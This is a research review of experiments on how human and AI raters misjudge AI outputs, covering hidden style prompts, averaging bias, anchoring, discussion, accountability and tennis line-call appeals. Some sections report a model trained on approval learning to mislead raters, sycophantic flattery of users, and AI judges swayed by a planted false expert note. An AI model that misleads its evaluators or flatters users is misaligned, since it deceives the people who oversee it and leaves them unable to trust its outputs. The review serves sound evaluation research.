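The two oldest experiments used models that developers have long since replaced. In the first, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to check AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers varied the style of the outputs by adding an instruction, hidden from the raters, to each prompt. One instruction told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, another told it to sound cautious and unsure, and two more called for complex or simple language. One group of raters scored the quality of the 1,500 outputs from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex each output was. The main text gives neither the number of raters nor a time limit.

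An instruction like this can change the facts in an output as well as its tone, so the raters' error counts are weak evidence on their own. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own labels as an estimate of the truth. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones. The main text plots these gaps but doesn't give the numbers. Crowd workers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false.

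The weak point is the researchers' reference labels, which they concede are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they expected to find and could often have guessed from an output's tone which instruction had produced it. Labels from independent fact-checkers who saw only a neutrally worded list of each output's claims would have been a better standard.

In another test from the same paper, which needed no expert labels, the researchers planted responses that the same model had written to a different prompt among 900 other outputs. Being irrelevant doesn't make a response less true, and the researchers told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Raters still marked the planted responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. Raters who have decided a response is bad seem to go on to find faults that aren't there, so splitting an overall score into separate questions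 doesn't guarantee that they will judge each question independently.

Overall scores were even less informative about truth. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score, and found that refusing to answer lowered it most and factual errors much less. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because good answers may also sound confident, but a reward model trained on such scores would learn to favour confidence either way.

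### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often raters misjudged a model's outputs before and after the model was trained to gain human approval. In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

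The training used automated substitutes for human approval. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences about chatbot responses. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Passing these tests correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

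| Task and training signal | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the model's answers became hardly any more correct. An error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. Raters did not try less hard after the training. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90%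 of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training was run with most of the relevant information missing. The program cut each passage to about a tenth of its length, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough to settle the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. When they re-ran the general reward-model version with a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of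 the design because it is realistic for human evaluation. The critics reply that the paper never mentions this.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, although it re-ran only one of the three set-ups. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the critique doesn't weaken its finding that people with three minutes and a bonus for accuracy approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. It's still unclear how often a properly trained model would give raters such convincing wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also trained a version on actual correctness, and its wrong answers misled raters far less often. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The best-known case is OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

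### Flattery

Flattery gives raters a personal reason to like an answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on sycophancy, which means excessively agreeing with or praising users. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants in the United States.

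Two of the three experiments used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose cases in which forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants (804 in one experiment, 801 in the other) imagined being that writer, without knowing the verdict, and read an AI-written reply that either approved of the behaviour or criticised it. In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set to approve or disapprove.

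Participants rated the approving replies higher in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 points in the first experiment with written dilemmas (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97), 0.90 in the second (0.56 to 1.25) and 0.46 in the live conversations (0.27 to 0.66), which are increases of roughly 9% to 15%. In the first written-dilemma experiment and the live conversations, participants were also about 13% more willing to return to the approving model with similar questions.

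In the second experiment, the researchers also told half the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI system had. Replies with the human label scored 0.64 points higher on quality. A false statement about authorship therefore changed ratings about as much as flattery did, and it shows bias more clearly because the text of the replies was identical.

Flattery also made participants judge themselves more "in the right", by 1.55 to 2.07 points after they read an approving reply to a written dilemma and by 1.03 points after a live conversation. Someone who has just been persuaded by a reply that they behaved well will naturally find the reply accurate. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Telling raters to reward honesty would not help much if flattery looks like honesty to them.

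Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference might come as much from people marking down criticism as from their rewarding praise. In the live conversations, no outsider judged who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to prefer the approving model. The written dilemmas do have an outside judgement, but it is the opinion of a Reddit forum.

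The results apply best to ratings that users give to their own conversations, such as a thumbs-up. A contractor who rates a stranger's conversation isn't the person being complimented and has no side in the quarrel to defend. Contractors may still reward replies that would please the user, but these experiments did not test that.

### One false claim in ten

Raters can also go wrong when they must give a single label to a text with several claims. A summary is usually defined as "faithful" only if the source document supports every part of it, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters instead call a summary faithful when most of it is right.

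Score each true claim 1 and each false claim 0. The strict rule takes the minimum of these scores, so a single 0 fails the text. An averaging rater responds to the mean. Suppose this rater passes any text in which at least half of the claims are true, and that three texts have ten claims each:

| False claims | Minimum | Mean | Strict rater | Averaging rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | faithful | faithful |
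| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | unfaithful | faithful |
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 | unfaithful | unfaithful |

The raters differ only on the text with one false claim, but that is enough to tell them apart. Over these three texts, the strict rater's labels correlate at 1.00 with the minimum and 0.63 with the mean, while the averaging rater's correlate at 0.50 and 0.99. The diagnostic test of Zhang and colleagues makes this comparison over whole datasets. If human labels correlate with the mean at least as strongly as with the minimum, the raters were probably not applying the strict rule.

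The datasets have only one label per summary, so the researchers had five AI models judge each sentence. A judge's mistakes affect the minimum much more than the mean. A judge that mislabels one claim in ten will mark all ten claims in a flawless text as true only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The minimum is then wrong for about 65% of flawless texts, while the mean falls only from 1.0 to about 0.9. As a result, even a strict rater's labels could end up closer to the mean.

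Zhang and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be to rule this out. The judge must mislabel fewer than 17.5% of sentences on one of their four datasets and fewer than 32.2% on another. On the remaining two, it only has to beat chance. To check the judges, they had a person label 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' verdicts. Every judge met the requirement on every dataset. The correlations below come from the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B.

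| Dataset | Summaries | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges for which the mean fits better | "Faithful" summaries that all five judges faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% |

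Raters may be averaging even when the differences are small. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 even when averaging produced 60% of the labels.

HaluEval provides little evidence about raters, though it looks like the strongest case, because its labels come from how the dataset was built and not from people who read and judged each summary. Its "faithful" examples are existing reference summaries of news articles, and its "unfaithful" ones are summaries that ChatGPT wrote to contain errors. AggreFact-Other is therefore the only human-labelled dataset on which all five judges agree, and there the margin of error for each correlation is at least as large as the gap for Qwen3-32B.

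Zhang and colleagues' manual check is more persuasive. They took summaries that had been labelled faithful but that all five judges had faulted, and a person compared the suspect sentences with the source. The sentences were unsupported in 22 of 28 cases in AggreFact-Other, 10 of 13 in AggreFact-CNN and 5 of 10 in DiverSumm, so some summaries with real errors had clearly been labelled faithful.

It is less certain that the raters averaged, because a strict rater who overlooks errors would produce much the same pattern. Suppose each text has ten claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, and a rater fails a text on finding any false claim but notices only 30% of them. A text with one false claim passes 70% of the time, and one with three passes 34% of the time. The rater is more likely to catch an error when there are more of them, so the labels follow the mean (correlation 0.49) more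 closely than the minimum (0.44), even with a perfect judge. Reminding this rater of the rule would not help, because the rater already applies it. A form that requires a verdict on each claim would help with both averaging and overlooked errors, though raters can also miss errors within a single claim. When Zhang and colleagues split sentences into smaller claims in two further datasets, the human labels for sentences again followed the mean more closely.

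Passing a text with one error matters most when that error is dangerous, for example when nine steps of a recipe are sound and the tenth would cause food poisoning. It also distorts the choice of automated checkers, because developers often rank them by agreement with human labels. If those labels excuse isolated errors, a checker that also excuses them will rank above one that applies the rule.

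### Time, tools and better raters

It is unclear whether professionals with more time and better tools would avoid these mistakes. Raters in the reading task had little chance to check anything, because they had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 3,800 English words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can evidently find the right answer, but those people had not first read a model's argument for the wrong one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the time or the raters' ability.

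Pay and tools alone do not prevent wrong judgements. The programming students who earned bonuses for correct verdicts and could run the code still approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. Hosking and colleagues suggest that a selected pool of trained and motivated raters would make fewer errors. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini model. The workers could search the web and completed about 25 ratings an hour. Their ratings matched reference labels from high-quality raters 75.1% of the time. A majority vote over about five and a half ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%. If every rating had the same independent 75% chance of being right, a vote of five would be right about 90% of the time. The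 shortfall suggests that raters tended to fail on the same sentences, even when they could search the web.

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time on its own. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then tested ten forms of AI help for the people checking them. Raters who could see the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too heavily, which is a form of anchoring. They did better when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If the whole gain came from the 280 sentences, the raters' accuracy on them rose from 71.3% to about 85%.

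The right tool can prevent a good share of errors, at least for single factual sentences. Jain and colleagues did not vary the time allowed, compare crowd workers with professional fact-checkers, or include a group without web search, so their results cannot separate the effects of time, skill and searching. No published experiment on AI outputs appears to do so. Such an experiment would randomly assign both crowd workers and professionals to short or long time limits, with and without search, and give them all the same outputs with known errors. It would also have to run for more than one session, because as Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict began to lower it.

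## Experiments on raters who are reviewed, advised or answerable

The raters who relied too heavily on Jain and colleagues' fact-checker had seen its verdict before they reached their own. A reviewer who can see the first rating is in much the same position. Raters may also have to discuss disagreements with colleagues, or justify a rating to someone who can reward or dismiss them. Most experiments on these situations had people judge something other than AI outputs, so their results should be applied to AI rating with some caution.

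### Seeing an earlier judgement

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how people label text when they can see a language model's suggestions. The text was 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, not AI output. Crowd workers chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or not wanting to catch the virus, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels listed as "suggested tags", listed the same way with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. In total, 410 people took part, including those in smaller replications with another model and with conversations from Boston.

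Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, perhaps because they also had to say how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions. A majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, and telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance.

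The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels, as a developer might. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against those who had. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Workers who had not seen them applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who had seen them applied it to 19.

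The experiment had no correct answers to compare the workers' labels with, so it does not establish whether the suggestions made their judgement worse. Someone choosing from 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of a theme they would have accepted anyway. Planting false suggestions would have helped to separate useful reminders from anchoring, but Schroeder and colleagues did not do this. GPT-4 does seem to have used some of the themes differently from people, though. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched the unassisted workers' (0.44), so the suggestions may have moved people towards an interpretation that the two models share. Either way, labels that people produce with a model's help are not independent of that model, and a team should not use them to evaluate it.

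Relying on the rater's label can also make review look better than it is, because agreement rises while the reviewer catches fewer mistakes. Suppose a rater and a reviewer each label 100 outputs, "safe" and "unsafe" are equally common, and each person is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, they agree on 68 outputs, kappa is 0.36, and the reviewer disagrees with 16 of the rater's 20 mistakes. If the reviewer instead copies the rater's label half the time and judges independently otherwise, they agree on 84 outputs and kappa rises to 0.68, but the reviewer disagrees with only 8 of the 20 mistakes.

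Replacing the human reviewer with an AI system does not remove the problem. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied AI judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as moving records from one database to another. These judges can read the full record of the agent's work, run code and inspect the resulting files, so they can check the outcome themselves. Each judge ruled on each task three times, and the researchers took the majority as its verdict. They then repeated the process with a sentence added to the prompt, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The added sentence was false whenever the judge's original verdict was right.

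The false sentence overturned some correct verdicts for all four judges and on all five datasets, up to a maximum of 40%. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required but still failed the agent, deferring to the expert. Brown and colleagues used other AI models to classify the reversals, and attributed 67% to 75% of those by the two Claude judges to this kind of deference, in which the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

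In further tests on one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note with a claim that the output had a particular fault had much more influence than a request to check for that fault. Confident wording increased the effect, as did naming a domain expert as the source. Naming a source without making a claim had no more effect than filler text of the same length. If an operation has to pass information from a first rater to an AI reviewer, it would therefore be safer to phrase it as a question than as a finding.

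The note also corrected some mistakes, because it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. It reversed 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 30% of its incorrect ones. At those rates, a judge that is right on 80 of 100 tasks would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain 6, leaving it right on 72. Brown and colleagues' best remedy, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews, cut the two rates to 5% and 12%. That would leave the judge right on about 78 tasks, still slightly fewer than the 80 it would get right without the note.

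These figures exaggerate the harm that an honest earlier review would do, since a competent first reviewer would usually agree with a good judge, not contradict every verdict. Some of the reversals are probably also chance. If a judge had an 80% chance of judging each task correctly on each run, the majority of three runs would be right about 90% of the time, so roughly one in ten correct verdicts would flip on a repeat with no note at all. Brown and colleagues report that even a hesitant note, whose writer admits to having only skimmed the work, overturned about 10% of correct verdicts. Unless the judges' verdicts were much more stable than in this example, that result is hard to tell from chance, whereas the 40% figure is well above what chance would produce.

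### Discussion and adjudication

Raters who disagree can also talk to each other. One rater may correct another's mistake by pointing out a fact they missed, or the outvoted rater may just give in to pressure, and it's impossible to tell which happened from the final label alone.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks, neither of which involved AI outputs. Some judged whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. Others used a written definition to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The workers first labelled ten items alone. The system then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed the item over two rounds of text chat. Each worker then privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable".

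On the sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after the discussion than before it. Two smaller groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, one of 26 workers who saw how others had voted and one of 24 who did not. Neither group became detectably more accurate. The benefit therefore seems to come from hearing other people's reasons rather than from learning that they disagree, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. The researchers left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable". If people who were wrong tended to choose that option, average accuracy would rise without anyone having learned the right answer.

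This result is still encouraging for cases like the garlic oil response. If one of the five raters had known about botulism, the other four would have outvoted that rater, but in a discussion the rater could have told them about it.

Groups were less likely to agree when their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the study's statistical model, the odds of agreeing were about one-ninth as high when everyone in a group blamed taste as when nobody did, and about a quarter as high when everyone blamed a fuzzy definition. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and those who had failed to agree may have called the case subjective to explain the failure.

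Agreement does not prove that a question had a right answer. In the same model, groups were no less likely to settle a dispute about sarcasm than one about where a person had lived, even though only the second task came with a definition. Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. When they settled a dispute, they were less likely to be correct if members thought the case needed more expertise than they had. A panel of crowd workers that unanimously approves a piece of medical advice may likewise lack the expertise to judge it.

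To check for conformity, Schaekermann and colleagues looked at 136 groups in which two workers had outvoted a third. Only about half of these groups ended with everyone on the majority's side, and they conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink. This is too generous, because the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that the dissenter won over. If half of the dissenters had given in to pressure and none had persuaded anybody, the result would have been the same. A stricter test would use items with known answers and compare how often a correct dissenter persuades an incorrect majority with how often that majority persuades the dissenter.

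The payment scheme may have encouraged conformity too. The researchers offered a $0.50 bonus for each case in which every group member chose the correct answer, so a dissenter who held out could not earn it. Private final votes and the "irresolvable" option worked against conformity, and similar operations would be wise to copy both.

Longer discussions can have a larger effect. In *Cicero* (2018), trained crowd workers argued over several turns, and individual accuracy on a word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Few judgements of AI outputs have answers as easy to defend as those in a word game, so gains of this size are unlikely in most safety reviews.

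Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, needed reliable grades to evaluate an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 retinal photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every image on which they differed until all three agreed. Measured against the agreed grades, the specialists had individually caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their original grades caught 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

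Much of this improvement was probably real correction. Three other doctors had also graded the images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority vote differed from the agreed grade. The most common reasons were that the doctors had missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels (36%) or that marks in the photograph, such as those from dust on the lens, had confused them (20%). Colleagues can point out such details in the image for everyone to check. The discussions among the three specialists also raised the severity of a grade more often than they lowered it, which is what one would expect if graders usually err by overlooking something.

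Some of the agreement came from settling grey areas in the official definitions, such as whether an image with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The specialists agreed on more precise dividing lines as they went along. This makes their grades more consistent, but another panel might have drawn the lines elsewhere. The policy question behind the psychiatrists' dispute over "boundaries" is more like these grey areas than like the missed bulges.

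Krause and colleagues had no standard from outside the panel. They measured the specialists' first grades against grades that the same three people later agreed on. Because the panel had to agree fully, one persuasive specialist could have led the others into a mistake. The panel also discussed only the images its members had graded differently, so it did not catch any signs of disease that all three had missed. A simple check would be to ask panel members to grade the same images again, alone, several weeks later. Those who had been persuaded would probably keep the agreed grade, while those who had only given way might return to their first one.

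The agreed grades did help the developers see whether their AI system was improving. When they gave it sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the agreed grades but by less than 1% against the majority vote. Errors in the majority grades probably hid most of the improvement. But the developers had also tuned the system on other images that specialists had graded in the same way, so part of the gain may come from matching the specialists' conventions.

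### Having to answer for a rating

A rater who expects to be questioned may think harder about the output or try to work out what the questioner wants to hear. The evidence comes from psychology experiments and research on staff appraisals, not from studies of AI rating.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), argue that how people respond to being accountable depends on what they know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position. If they know the audience's views and have no position to defend, the easiest course is to move towards those views. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they can't prepare an agreeable answer, so they consider several sides of the question and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. People who have already taken a position spend most of their effort justifying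 it. The paper's experiment supported all three predictions.

When raters are asked for their reasons should therefore matter. Raters who know from the start that they will be asked have a motive to read carefully, while those asked only after submitting a rating are more likely to defend it than to look at the output again. The reviewer's reputation should matter too. If raters know that a reviewer always marks down responses that refuse a user's request, they can avoid trouble by doing the same, and their agreement with the reviewer will rise whether or not the refusals were justified.

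Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or increase it. Accountability is most likely to encourage careful thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result, and whose views they don't know. These conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock's summary in The Atlantic is that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

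Accountability may also change what people say they think without changing what they actually think, according to a National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts. A rating records only what the rater says. To check whether its raters were conforming, an operation could compare their ordinary ratings with ratings they knew no reviewer would see.

In *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, Klimoski and Inks (1990) argued that raters who expect to answer for an appraisal tend to choose one their audience will accept. In staff appraisal, that audience often includes the person being appraised. Hall (2015), reviewing later research, cites their study as evidence that accountability can lead to flawed evaluations.

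A later experiment with the same main title, *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), suggests that this pressure is strongest when the work is poor. In it, 261 students rated a fictitious subordinate's clerical work after learning whether the subordinate had a high or low opinion of that work. The subordinate's opinion affected ratings of poor work but not of good work. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, a developer's confidence in its model would most influence ratings of the worst outputs, which a safety team most needs to identify. An experiment with students and an imaginary subordinate is weak evidence for that prediction, but it would be easy to test by telling a random subset of raters that the developer considers the model safe.

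Ratings also tend to become more lenient when they have consequences. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined 22 studies, with a total sample of 57,775, to compare appraisals that affected pay or promotion with appraisals for research, feedback or training. The appraisals with consequences were about a third of a standard deviation more favourable. Earlier studies had split roughly evenly on whether the purpose mattered.

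A shift of that size would matter to a safety team with a fixed pass mark. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average, so that 16% of outputs fail. If raters became a third of a standard deviation more lenient, only 9% of the same outputs would fail.

The shift may not be as large in AI rating. A manager has to keep working with an employee after a harsh appraisal, and a rater has no such relationship with the model. But a contractor may depend on a client that wants a favourable result. Pressure could also make raters stricter, for example if the operation dismisses people who miss an unsafe output but never questions those who flag a harmless one.

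### The missing test of appeals

No one appears to have published a randomised test of an appeal procedure among raters of AI outputs. The result of such a test cannot be predicted from the experiments on anchoring, discussion and accountability, because they suggest effects in opposite directions. The person deciding an appeal should be more likely to keep the original rating after seeing it, but more likely to overturn it if the complaint is confident. A first rater who has to respond to the appeal is already committed to the rating and will probably defend it, even if it was careless.

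Appeals could also affect ratings that nobody contests. Raters who expect developers to challenge only "unsafe" labels may start to avoid giving that label, and a study of appeal outcomes alone would not detect this.

A useful trial would include outputs whose correct labels independent experts had already settled. Researchers could randomly choose which batches the developer may contest, and tell only some raters beforehand that appeals are possible. They could also randomize whether the second judge of a contested rating sees the first rating and the complaint or only the output, which would test blind re-rating. They could then count the mistakes that appeals corrected and the correct ratings that appeals overturned, and measure any change in how readily raters used the "unsafe" label. For now, the closest evidence on how review and appeal affect first judgements comes from other institutions,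 including professional tennis and the board that hears American veterans' claims.

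## Natural experiments with review and appeal outside AI

Studies of AI rating seldom measure how raters behave once someone can overturn their ratings. Three institutions outside AI offer evidence, because each introduced or changed a review procedure while people went on making real decisions. Professional tennis let players challenge line calls, an American board had lawyers check a random sample of its draft decisions on veterans' benefits, and England's exams regulator limited the reasons for which a reviewer could change a mark. These cases differ in how much they can reveal about rating AI outputs.

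### Line calls in tennis

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that works out where a tennis ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From March 2006, tournaments on surfaces other than clay began to let players use it to challenge calls. Officials first call the ball in or out without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. A player has two or three challenges per set and loses one only if the call was right. After a challenge, a large screen shows everyone in the stadium where the ball landed, and the umpire reverses the call if it was wrong.

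Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could study how challenges affected officials' first calls because Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge. They compared 109 men's singles matches from that period with 589 matches in which players could challenge. The recorded positions gave them a correct answer for every ball, including those that nobody challenged, whereas an AI rating operation has correct answers only for its gold items. The Hawk-Eye data do not include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from who won each point, whether play continued, and the records of challenges, and checked their method against match videos.

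| Per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of a line | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Ball out, first called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball in, first called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistaken first calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Officials made slightly fewer mistakes overall when players could challenge their calls. The mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points (standard error 0.8) after adjustment for ball speed, the score and the type of match, so the drop may be due to chance. There is no sign that officials became careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes.

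The mix of mistakes changed more clearly, with mistaken "in" calls partly replacing mistaken "out" calls. Among balls within 20 mm of the line on either side, officials called 42.8% in without challenges and 49.0% with them. For balls just outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 points from about 25%. For balls just inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points within 20 mm and by 7.7 points between 20 and 40 mm. The overturned calls alone would not have shown this shift. They included 297 mistaken "in" calls and 192 mistaken "out" calls, although officials had made almost equal numbers of each (879 and 890).

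### Why officials called more balls in

Almog and colleagues think the reason is what happens after a reversal. If officials call a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is normally over. If they call a ball out and Hawk-Eye shows it was in, the call has already stopped play, and the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. Players can dispute that decision too, so a mistaken "out" call causes officials more trouble.

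A simple decision rule shows how this could change calls without any change in eyesight. Suppose an official believes that a ball was in with probability p, and let c_in and c_out be the costs to the official of a mistaken "in" call and a mistaken "out" call. The expected cost is (1 − p)c_in for calling the ball in and p × c_out for calling it out, so the official should call it in when

p > c_in / (c_in + c_out).

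If a mistaken "in" call and a mistaken "out" call are equally bad, the official calls the ball in when they think the chance that it was in is above 50%. If a mistaken "out" call becomes one and a half times as bad as a mistaken "in" call, the threshold falls to 40%, and the official calls some balls in that they think were probably out. Almog and colleagues do not estimate how bad each mistake is, so this rule illustrates their explanation without testing it.

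The overturn rates fit this explanation. Players' challenges reversed 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. An official who only wanted to be overruled less often would therefore have called more close balls out. Officials instead called more of them in, so they probably cared more about which kind of call was reversed than about how many were.

Officials may instead have learned from Hawk-Eye, although learning alone does not explain well why they made more mistakes on the closest serves. Before players could challenge, officials called too many close balls out, which matches research on how people perceive moving objects. Seeing the true landing points could have helped them correct this bias, and with challenges, wrong "out" calls and wrong "in" calls became almost equally common. Correcting the bias should have reduced mistakes, but the mistake rate on serves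 within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%, possibly because officials overcorrected.

Extra care may also not help officials call the closest serves, because serves are much faster than other shots (an average of 150 km/h, compared with 83 km/h). On the slower shots, officials made 2.3 percentage points fewer mistakes within 100 mm of the line (standard error 1.2), perhaps because they paid closer attention. When a very fast ball lands almost on the line, officials who can't see it any better can still change which call they favour when in doubt.

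A third possibility is that someone told officials to call more balls in. A leading official from that period told the researchers that this did not happen and that training and assessment had not changed substantially.

Within matches, officials also shifted their later calls away from the type of mistake Hawk-Eye had just corrected. After a reversed "out" call, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after an upheld "out" call. After a reversed "in" call, they were 6.7 points less likely to call them in than after an upheld "in" call, though this result is less certain (p = 0.078). The difference in strength between the two reactions could easily be due to chance in this comparison (p = 0.36), although Almog and colleagues suggest that officials react more strongly to a reversed "out" call. Either learning or embarrassment could explain the pattern.

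The comparison between tournaments has its own weaknesses. Challenges were not assigned at random, and most of the tournaments without them came earlier. The main estimate of the shift, 14.5 points, is the change in mistakes just outside the line minus the average change in the first 40 mm inside it. This estimate fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15) when the researchers used only events observed both with and without challenges.

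The way the researchers inferred calls could also slightly exaggerate the rise in mistaken "in" calls. A successful challenge reveals such a mistake, but without a challenge, it appears in the data only if the player who hit the ball out won the point or the rally went on for at least three more strokes. This is unlikely to account for the whole 8.6-point rise. Almog and colleagues also cite two studies of the challenge system that Major League Baseball introduced in 2026. Both found that umpires adjusted their close calls in response to challenges.

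### What line calls suggest about safety labels

How this shift affects Hawk-Eye's value depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A planner who expected officials to keep calling as before would have predicted 10.2 remaining mistakes per 100 close balls, but there were 9.0. If all mistakes are equally bad and correcting them has no downside, Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in officials' behaviour made Hawk-Eye worth about 32% more than the planner would have expected. If a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the planner would have overestimated Hawk-Eye's value.

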